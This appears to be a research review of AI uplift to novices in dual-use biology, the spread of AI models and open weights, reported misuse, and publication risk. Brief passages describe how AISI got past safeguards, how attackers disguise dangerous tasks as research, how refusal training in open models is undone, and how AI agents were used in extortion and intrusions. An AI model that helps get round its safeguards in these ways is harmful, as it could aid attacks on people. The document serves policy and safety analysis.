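*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments attempted difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Forty-seven had a science or engineering background and could program, and most of these 47 did a single task, either with AI or with only the internet. The other ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those using AI had access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

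Novices had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly with AI (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but odds ratios can make an effect sound bigger than it is. Accuracy a little more than tripled, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, so novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

Novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25 percent. Some novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Novices using AI were also overconfident, scoring only about 45 percent when they said they were completely certain.

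AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helps most on such a task by finding the right literature, and that handing out the paper removed this advantage. This would fit the evidence on how hard it is to access knowledge, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, which may also have affected the result.

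The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar benefit for written plans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people using only the internet. AISI also states that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, and the more frequent users may simply have been more persistent.

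Zhang and colleagues argue that AI may be lowering the barriers of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support this for knowledge that people can use at a keyboard. The study involved no hands-on work, and they describe the effect in a physical laboratory as an open question.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI supplies the skill that text leaves out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

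Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They started by learning to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. They then moved on to the three core tasks: keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The remaining task was to measure genetic material. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them only safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. Participants worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

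The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models available at the start included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks. With so few successes, the effect of AI is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

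The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The experts and experienced forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also guessed too high, expecting 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but poor evidence that AI did not help at all.

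AI seemed to help most with cell culture. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it. Dropouts probably don't explain this gap, since the groups lost 13 and 12 people. But the researchers made many comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance.

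Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this analysis, there is about an 86 percent chance that AI helps at all.

The trial shows no sign that small gains on separate tasks multiply, though in principle they could. If three tasks were independent and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, finishing all three would be nearly three times as likely. In the same kind of analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only 1.32 times, though with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

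The AI group also got further through the tasks. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each task's steps are sequential and people who get ahead early tend to stay ahead. Still, people who completed more steps might finish if they had more time.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some things better by watching, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or tell whether they look healthy. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell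 culture, unlike in AISI's internal studies.

One of the most important results, which has little to do with AI, is that more than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five of the group completed all the core tasks in about 156 hours of laboratory time. By contrast, Collins found nobody who had built a TEA laser from written sources alone. However, cell culture is a much older and more standard technique, and beginners can now watch experts do it on video.

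Active Site made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to join the stages into one project. But other conditions made it harder, since participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had much less reason to persist than someone pursuing a goal of their own. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

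### How much of the failure came from bad advice

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, later reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task, which began with a planning stage that participants could complete entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose the right components from a larger set and then a suitable way to join them.

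The original analysis found little difficulty at this stage, counting 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues counted what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
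| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials (21 percent) succeeded. On the new count, 12 of the 29 with a workable plan succeeded, so Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate in the hands-on part "could be as high as 41%". They found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that vague or badly written questions made the problem worse. Hong and colleagues had also noticed frequent errors in this task.

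The 41 percent figure comes from 29 people who were not a random sample. Anyone who reached a workable plan despite unreliable advice was probably more careful than average, or better at spotting mistakes, and both would help in the laboratory. The other 31 people who requested materials might have done worse even with the same plan. If all 60 had had that plan, the success rate would have been 20 percent (12 people) if none of the 31 succeeded, and 41 percent (about 25 people) if they did as well as the 29. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the 31 would have failed even with a workable plan.

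Counting only the last attempt may also raise the figure. Someone with a good plan might have made a mistake in the laboratory, blamed the plan and switched to a worse one. Their failure would then count as a planning failure, although the original problem was practical. The sample is also so small that chance alone would leave a range of roughly 25 to 60 percent.

The reanalysis still shows that at least some of the failures that looked like missing hands-on skill began with wrong explicit knowledge. The novices did not know enough to reject it, which is a problem of absorptive capacity. Hands-on skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed.

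Sandbrink's prediction therefore fits the 2025 models poorly. The models seem to have helped most with cell culture, a largely manual task, probably because they could give beginners clear steps to follow. They did badly at a planning task that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. If the 41 percent rate applied to everyone who requested materials, correct advice to every participant could at most have roughly doubled the number who succeeded at the DNA task. Only another laboratory trial can show how novices would use the newer models' advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as future work in November 2026.

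### Learning an expert's unwritten rules

AI might also help by working out what experts do but can't explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). The current draft dates from October 2026, but the main experiment used GPT-4o, released in 2024.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a primary-school pupil had made a mistake. Each included one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o then listed the steps the experts seemed to follow in deciding what to say. The researchers compared this list with a three-step guide that an earlier team had produced by interviewing four expert tutors.

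They then asked 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes, either with one of the guides or with no guidance. Without guidance, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The interview-based guide reduced the gap to 0.43 points, and GPT-4o's list raised scores by a further 0.52 points, which closed it. A list that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations worked no better than the interview-based guide, so the examples of expert behaviour seem to have mattered.

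The improvement came mainly from more caring replies. In its list, GPT-4o told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. The interview-based guide also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of many options. So the experts had already put at least part of this knowledge into words, and GPT-4o's list made it easier to notice. The usefulness of the replies did not differ significantly between the two guides. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and its scores may be biased towards the kind of advice it gives, although the researchers report similar results with other models.

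The same method may not work in a laboratory. A tutoring conversation records almost everything the expert did, because the expert's work was to write a reply, whereas laboratory notes leave out how someone held a tool or why they decided to wait another day. AI might recover more from video or detailed measurements, if laboratories kept them, but it still could not learn from a factor that nobody had recorded, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

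### Which laboratory skills matter

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They and four SecureBio colleagues estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn, based on their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
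| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common problems with known solutions | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a new kind of failure | Years |

They accept that expert judgment is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills near the top of the table, so governments should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, the thousands of high-school students who take part in iGEM each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

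Most of those people had teachers, working equipment and no need for secrecy. Many degree courses also take years, so the number of graduates does not show how quickly someone can learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. Its cell culture results support SecureBio's estimate that people can learn basic manual skills within weeks. Very few participants completed the whole sequence, which shows that being able to do some of the tasks is not enough. This doesn't contradict the table, since eight weeks is near the lower end of "weeks to months".

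Other researchers, including Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, think expert judgment is still the main obstacle. The two sides disagree more about which skills a harmful project needs than about how long skills take to learn. Basic skills may be enough if the work goes as the protocol describes, but experiments often fail in unfamiliar ways, and then someone must work out why. A laboratory trial with harmless tasks can measure how often novices get stuck on such failures, but it can't show whether a real weapon would require more judgment than those tasks.

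AI may also help with the harder skills. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 improved a laboratory protocol over several rounds of experiments. SecureBio thinks people take months or years to learn how to adapt a protocol. But the test did not involve novices, so it does not show that a beginner could have carried out and reported the experiments well enough for GPT-5 to improve the protocol.

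*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that trials should pay more attention to experts, because AI will help them do something dangerous before it helps beginners. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since an expert is more likely to notice wrong advice and to ask the right next question. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and they may already know much of what the AI can tell them.

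### Developers' assessments of newer models

AI companies assess their models' biological capabilities before releasing them, so their judgments cover newer models than the trials do. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new ones.

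Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and states that its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. During the year, Anthropic had become less certain about whether its models fell below CB-2. In June, it called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 did so "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

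Anthropic's CB-1 judgment does not necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial, in which AI did not significantly raise the completion rate. The models Anthropic assessed came about a year later, and someone with a basic technical background may already know more than the trial's participants did. Anthropic also has to decide on precautions before anyone can prove that a model is dangerous. Its judgment is a reason to take the newer models seriously, but it doesn't measure how much more often people would succeed with them.

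*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2, but warned that this conclusion might rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. It also criticised Anthropic for not reporting any independent check of this judgment. The review estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do.

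Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. That is a serious limitation if the remaining barrier is expert judgment, because experts have to assess whether the model's judgment is as good as theirs, and there are few such experts.

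An attacker also may not be able to get a model to do everything it can do. In Zhang's study, however, 89.6 percent of the people using AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Anthropic later restricted access much more tightly. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

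Such safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, but the effort required varied greatly. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. Open-weight models are much harder to protect, because people who download them can cheaply undo the training that makes the models refuse dangerous requests.

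## How quickly published AI methods and models have spread

Because people can copy computer files exactly, AI know-how can spread much faster than laboratory skill. The copy's usefulness depends on what the developer published. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) set out eight levels of availability, from a mere idea to a ready-made product. He argued that the fewer details researchers share, the more expertise others need to reproduce the work.

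### Four forms of publication

Most cases fit one of four forms, each of which leaves the recipient with less to do than the one before:

- An idea, or news that something works. The recipient has to find a method, write the code, collect data and pay for the computing power to train a model.
- A full description, usually a research paper. The recipient knows the method but still has to write and debug the code, collect data and pay for training.
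- Working code. The recipient can skip most of the programming but usually still needs data, and always needs computing power for training.
- Trained weights, the numbers a model has learned. The recipient only has to run the model.

Hagendorff ranked source code as more available than a trained model. For someone who only wants to use a large model, the trained model should rank higher, because training one costs far more than running it.

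### Two students copy GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the largest version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (weights), because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages over the next few months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this left time between releases to study the risks and benefits.

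That August, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy. Neither student had worked on language models before, according to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and kept most of its settings. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it.

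OpenAI had described its training data as web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, but had said little about how it cleaned them. The students made up their own cleaning rules. They tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about the details, without success. Their copy still predicted text about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran.

Unlike the builders of TEA lasers, the students did not need to talk to anyone who had already succeeded, because they had working code for something very similar and could use a numerical score to see how close they were. Their guesses about the data also turned out to matter little. But they were better placed than ordinary members of the public, because they were studying computer science, had two Brown professors as co-authors, and had $50,000 of free computing, which few people could get.

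Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own version of the model on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him not to. He later decided not to release it.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but accepted that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could copy such models anyway. Oren Etzioni, who ran the laboratory that helped make Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

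The withholding lasted nine months, but the Brown copy made it largely ineffective after six. Because GPT-2's writing was unreliable, it gave spammers and propagandists few new abilities, so the lack of known misuse does not show that copying is harmless.

The students released their data along with their model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the data almost 500,000 times a month. Copying GPT-2 also became much cheaper. By May 2024, according to Willison (2024), anyone who rented a server with eight suitable chips could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20, though that version has less than a tenth of the parameters of the one the students copied.

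### Who reproduced GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, traces how such models spread afterward and covers nine of them up to late 2022.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But nobody succeeded in deliberately copying GPT-3 until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after the paper. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had helped to found, had tried and failed. The copy took longer than the better model partly because companies that could afford to train such a large model usually preferred to design their own.

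Computing power was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. The equivalent figures for Meta were about $1.7 million and $6 million, lower mainly because it had newer chips. Data was comparatively cheap, and most of the necessary insights were public.

Expertise came second. A team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, including finding out why a training run had gone wrong. Money could replace some of this skill. Cottier estimates that with about $10 million for computing, four people with that much experience between them could pay for enough failed attempts to eventually succeed. With $2 million, they would have had to get nearly everything right the first time, which only the best three to seven laboratories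 could do. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they fit what happened. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a government.

DeepMind and Google already had the staff and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not appreciated how useful it would be or how predictably models improved with size. They learned both from the publicity about GPT-3, which Cottier ranks above free computing and open-source tools as a factor that sped up copying. Attention hazards work in the same way, by alerting people to the value of something they could already do.

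Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work on GPT-3, someone else would have made the same discoveries in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. This estimate is relevant to counterfactual possession, the case in which an attacker would have obtained the knowledge even without the publication. Keeping GPT-3 secret would probably have delayed a laboratory like DeepMind by months rather than years.

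The study could only count models that their makers had announced. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher about a year after training the model, so outsiders at the time would have underestimated how fast GPT-3 was spreading. Any secret government projects would be missing from the count.

Running a trained model was far easier than training one. In July 2022 an international project released the weights of BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. Cottier estimated that running it for a day would cost $240 in computing, and that a very good computer science graduate could set it up within three months. Hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model themselves, while only about ten organisations had trained one.

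### Reasoning models in 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model to do this by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, but did not publish the method. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the gap between R1 and the first closed model to reach its score at 130 days.

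In September, DeepSeek already had a strong general model to train further, and it may have been working on reasoning before OpenAI's announcement. The 130 days therefore do not measure how long it takes to turn an idea into a working model.

University groups reproduced parts of DeepSeek's method within days of its publication. Students at Berkeley used it to teach a small model a number puzzle for less than $30. Soon afterwards, a Stanford-led group gave a larger model useful reasoning skills with 1,000 worked examples and less than half an hour of training on 16 chips. Both groups started with open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already paid for the expensive initial training. They showed that a training technique can spread almost immediately among people who have a model to apply it to.

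The cases give a rough idea of what each form of publication left the recipient to supply.

| Published | Case | Who used it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | o1-preview, matched by DeepSeek-R1 | A company with its own leading model | About $6 million, without earlier experiments |
| A full description | GPT-3, copied as OPT-175B | A core team of 11 at Meta | About $6 million, with experiments |
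| Working code for a similar model | GPT-2, copied at Brown | Two master's students | About $50,000 |
| Trained weights | BLOOM | One very good graduate | About $240 a day |

The four forms can't be compared fairly across the rows, because GPT-2 was much smaller than the other models and chips improved over the period. The last row is the most informative, since BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3. The price of reproducing GPT-3 from its description would have covered more than 60 years of running BLOOM.

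### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Most people who want a powerful model of their own now wait for a company to give one away, and the wait has been short. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score a closed model had reached on a general index 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month before, and it grows each day until another open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

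Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, counting an open model as caught up if the closed model was not clearly better. The average rose to six months when the open model had to score higher. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind.

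General scores may not reflect dangerous abilities, so tests of cyberattack skills are more relevant here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI later found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

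| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | April | General, one model | About 8 months |
| AISI | July | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Companies also don't release some of their best models, so the time from when an ability first exists to when anyone can download it is longer than any of these figures.

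It is not clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on cyberattacks through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have since gained ground. Epoch AI's figure for the general gap rose from three months to four. A sudden advance can also widen the gap for a while. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. In July, a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

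These lags also depend on the decisions of a few companies. Training a leading model still takes a lot of money and skill, and only a handful of the firms that can do it release the weights publicly. If all of them stopped, the lag for everyone else could grow from months to years, but a single company that continued would be enough to keep it short.

### What it takes to run and remake an open model

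The best open models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, which requires the memory of 19 chips of the kind used to train the $20 copy of GPT-2. But people can rent such chips by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the model.

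One long attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open models.

Remaking a published model is harder than using it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Someone with the weights can use the model and train it further, but doesn't know everything its makers did.

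### AI agents that reproduce research

AI agents could do some of the extra work needed to use a method from its description rather than its code. In April 2025 OpenAI published *PaperBench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. Each agent had to write its own code and run the experiments, and graders marked the result against a detailed checklist that the papers' authors helped write. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD holders and students scored 41 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 27 percent for the best model.

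Agents did better when they had the code. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark from researchers at Princeton, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the program working and reproduce the results. The best agent completed 21 percent of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 percent on them after the researchers corrected some grading errors, and the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

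Getting someone else's program to run used to take hours of fixing software versions and finding missing files. Knowing how to do this is weak tacit knowledge, and agents now seem able to work most of it out. Writing all the code for an experiment from the paper alone is harder. The *PaperBench* scores on this task come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so they are best read as a minimum for what agents can do today. If agents become reliable at it, a full description of an AI method would be almost as useful as the code, and withholding the code would delay others very little.

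Even if an AI agent writes GPT-3's training program perfectly, running it still costs millions of dollars at the prices Meta paid. Agents would help most with methods that are cheap to run, such as the fine-tuning that the Berkeley and Stanford groups did.

### Firms adopt AI more slowly than laboratories copy it

Businesses have been much slower to use AI than developers have been to copy it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. About four in five of these businesses still did not use AI roughly three years after ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022. That is a large awareness-practice gap, but a short delay compared with the decades that countries took on average to adopt older technologies.

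Open weights do not close this gap by themselves. DeepSeek-R1 was a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is a market-research firm's opinion and surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with open models from the summer of 2026, which they consider capable of much of the coding work that companies pay for. These later models were more useful than R1, though no easier to download.

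The slow spread of models among firms is a poor guide to how soon someone will misuse one. A firm has to decide which tasks to give the model, connect it to its own systems, check the output and persuade staff to use it. A criminal working alone can skip most of this and may not mind if the output is often wrong.

### Who has used AI for harm

In 2025, AI companies reported catching people with very different levels of skill misusing their models. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The same report described a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) who apparently could not have written the difficult parts without AI. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent to do most of the work in attacks on about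 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

OpenAI's reports that year described more modest gains. Most of the people it caught were using AI to speed up what they already did, such as fraud, propaganda and hacking. Both companies' reports suggest that AI made experienced groups faster and gave some people with little skill new abilities. The reports can't show how large either gain was, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without AI.

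The known cases are also only part of the total. A company can see what happens on its own service, but not on its competitors' or on a private computer. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models where no one can monitor them, and that developers cannot withdraw a model once others have copies. Anyone who expects a company to ban them has a reason to use an open-weight model instead. Victims of an attack often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

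Undercounting probably also distorts what the reports show about who the attackers are. Careless beginners are easier to catch than professionals who split a job into innocent-looking requests, so skilled attackers may be more common than the reports suggest. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and an amateur who achieves something surprising makes a better story than a routine fraud. A low number of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare, and a rise may mean only that the companies are looking harder.

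### Runnable software and recipes

The colonists who followed printed saltpetre recipes could take months to find out whether they had succeeded. Someone who downloads a model gets an exact copy of something that already works, and they usually find out within minutes if they have set it up wrongly. Of the seven conditions for using published knowledge, only awareness and motive are about as hard to meet as before. The materials and equipment needed are essentially computing power, which people can rent, and the file already contains most of the skill.

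How much this speeds up harm depends on what the model produces. In a cyberattack, the output is software, so the attacker can run it at once, see whether it works and ask the model to fix it. There may be no slow, manual stage left. Real networks are harder targets than AISI's simulated ones, which had no defenders, but an attacker can try many of them with little effort.

An open-weight model could reach thousands of people on the day of its release, but in biology its output is advice. Users still need a laboratory, materials and enough skill to carry out the advice and recognise when it is wrong. Few of the novices in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks, with or without AI.

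## Estimating the time from publication to harmful use

Students reproduced parts of DeepSeek's method within days of its publication, while China took about nine years to test its first atomic bomb. To estimate how soon a new publication might lead to harm, we need to know who could use it, who would have learned the same thing anyway, and what defenders can do in the meantime.

### Which attackers gain most

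Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to judge whether publishing a piece of research makes misuse more or less likely. They compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so research that fails their test could still be worth publishing.

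Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, because a publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have obtained the knowledge without it. The attacker might discover it independently or get it from other attackers. Another research group might also publish it soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, every group could justify publishing by saying that another group would do so anyway. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to publish, but a forecast has to include the chance that another group will publish, as Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 did.

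To use the research, an attacker must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Attackers can sometimes use research meant for defenders. For example, a forger can test fake text against a published detection system and revise it until the system no longer flags it.

The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Some invented numbers illustrate it.

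| Attacker | Chance of success without the publication | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| Trained group | 5% | 60% | 55 |
| State laboratory | 90% | 95% | 5 |

Which groups a publication helps depends on the knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable groups gain from reading about it. If a hacking tool needs almost no skill, publishing it helps even beginners. Within one AI publication, strong groups gain most from the scientific insight, weaker groups gain most from the code, and people who can't afford to train a model gain most from the weights.

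A group that gains less per attacker can still account for more of the extra harm if it is much larger. If 10,000 novices and ten trained groups all tried, the numbers in the table would give 100 extra successes among the novices and between five and six among the trained groups.

### How much defenders gain

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher's 2003 account of how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. To protect themselves completely, owners had to stop using master keys, and this had to be done building by building. Publishing nuclear knowledge favors attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build better shelters.

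Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect such calls, but someone would have to monitor private conversations and deal with false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

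They wrote in 2020, mainly about fake text and voices. AI that finds flaws in software is closer to the case where publication helps defence, because a software company can run the same model on its own code and fix what it finds. That helps only if customers install the fix.

### Ideas and attention

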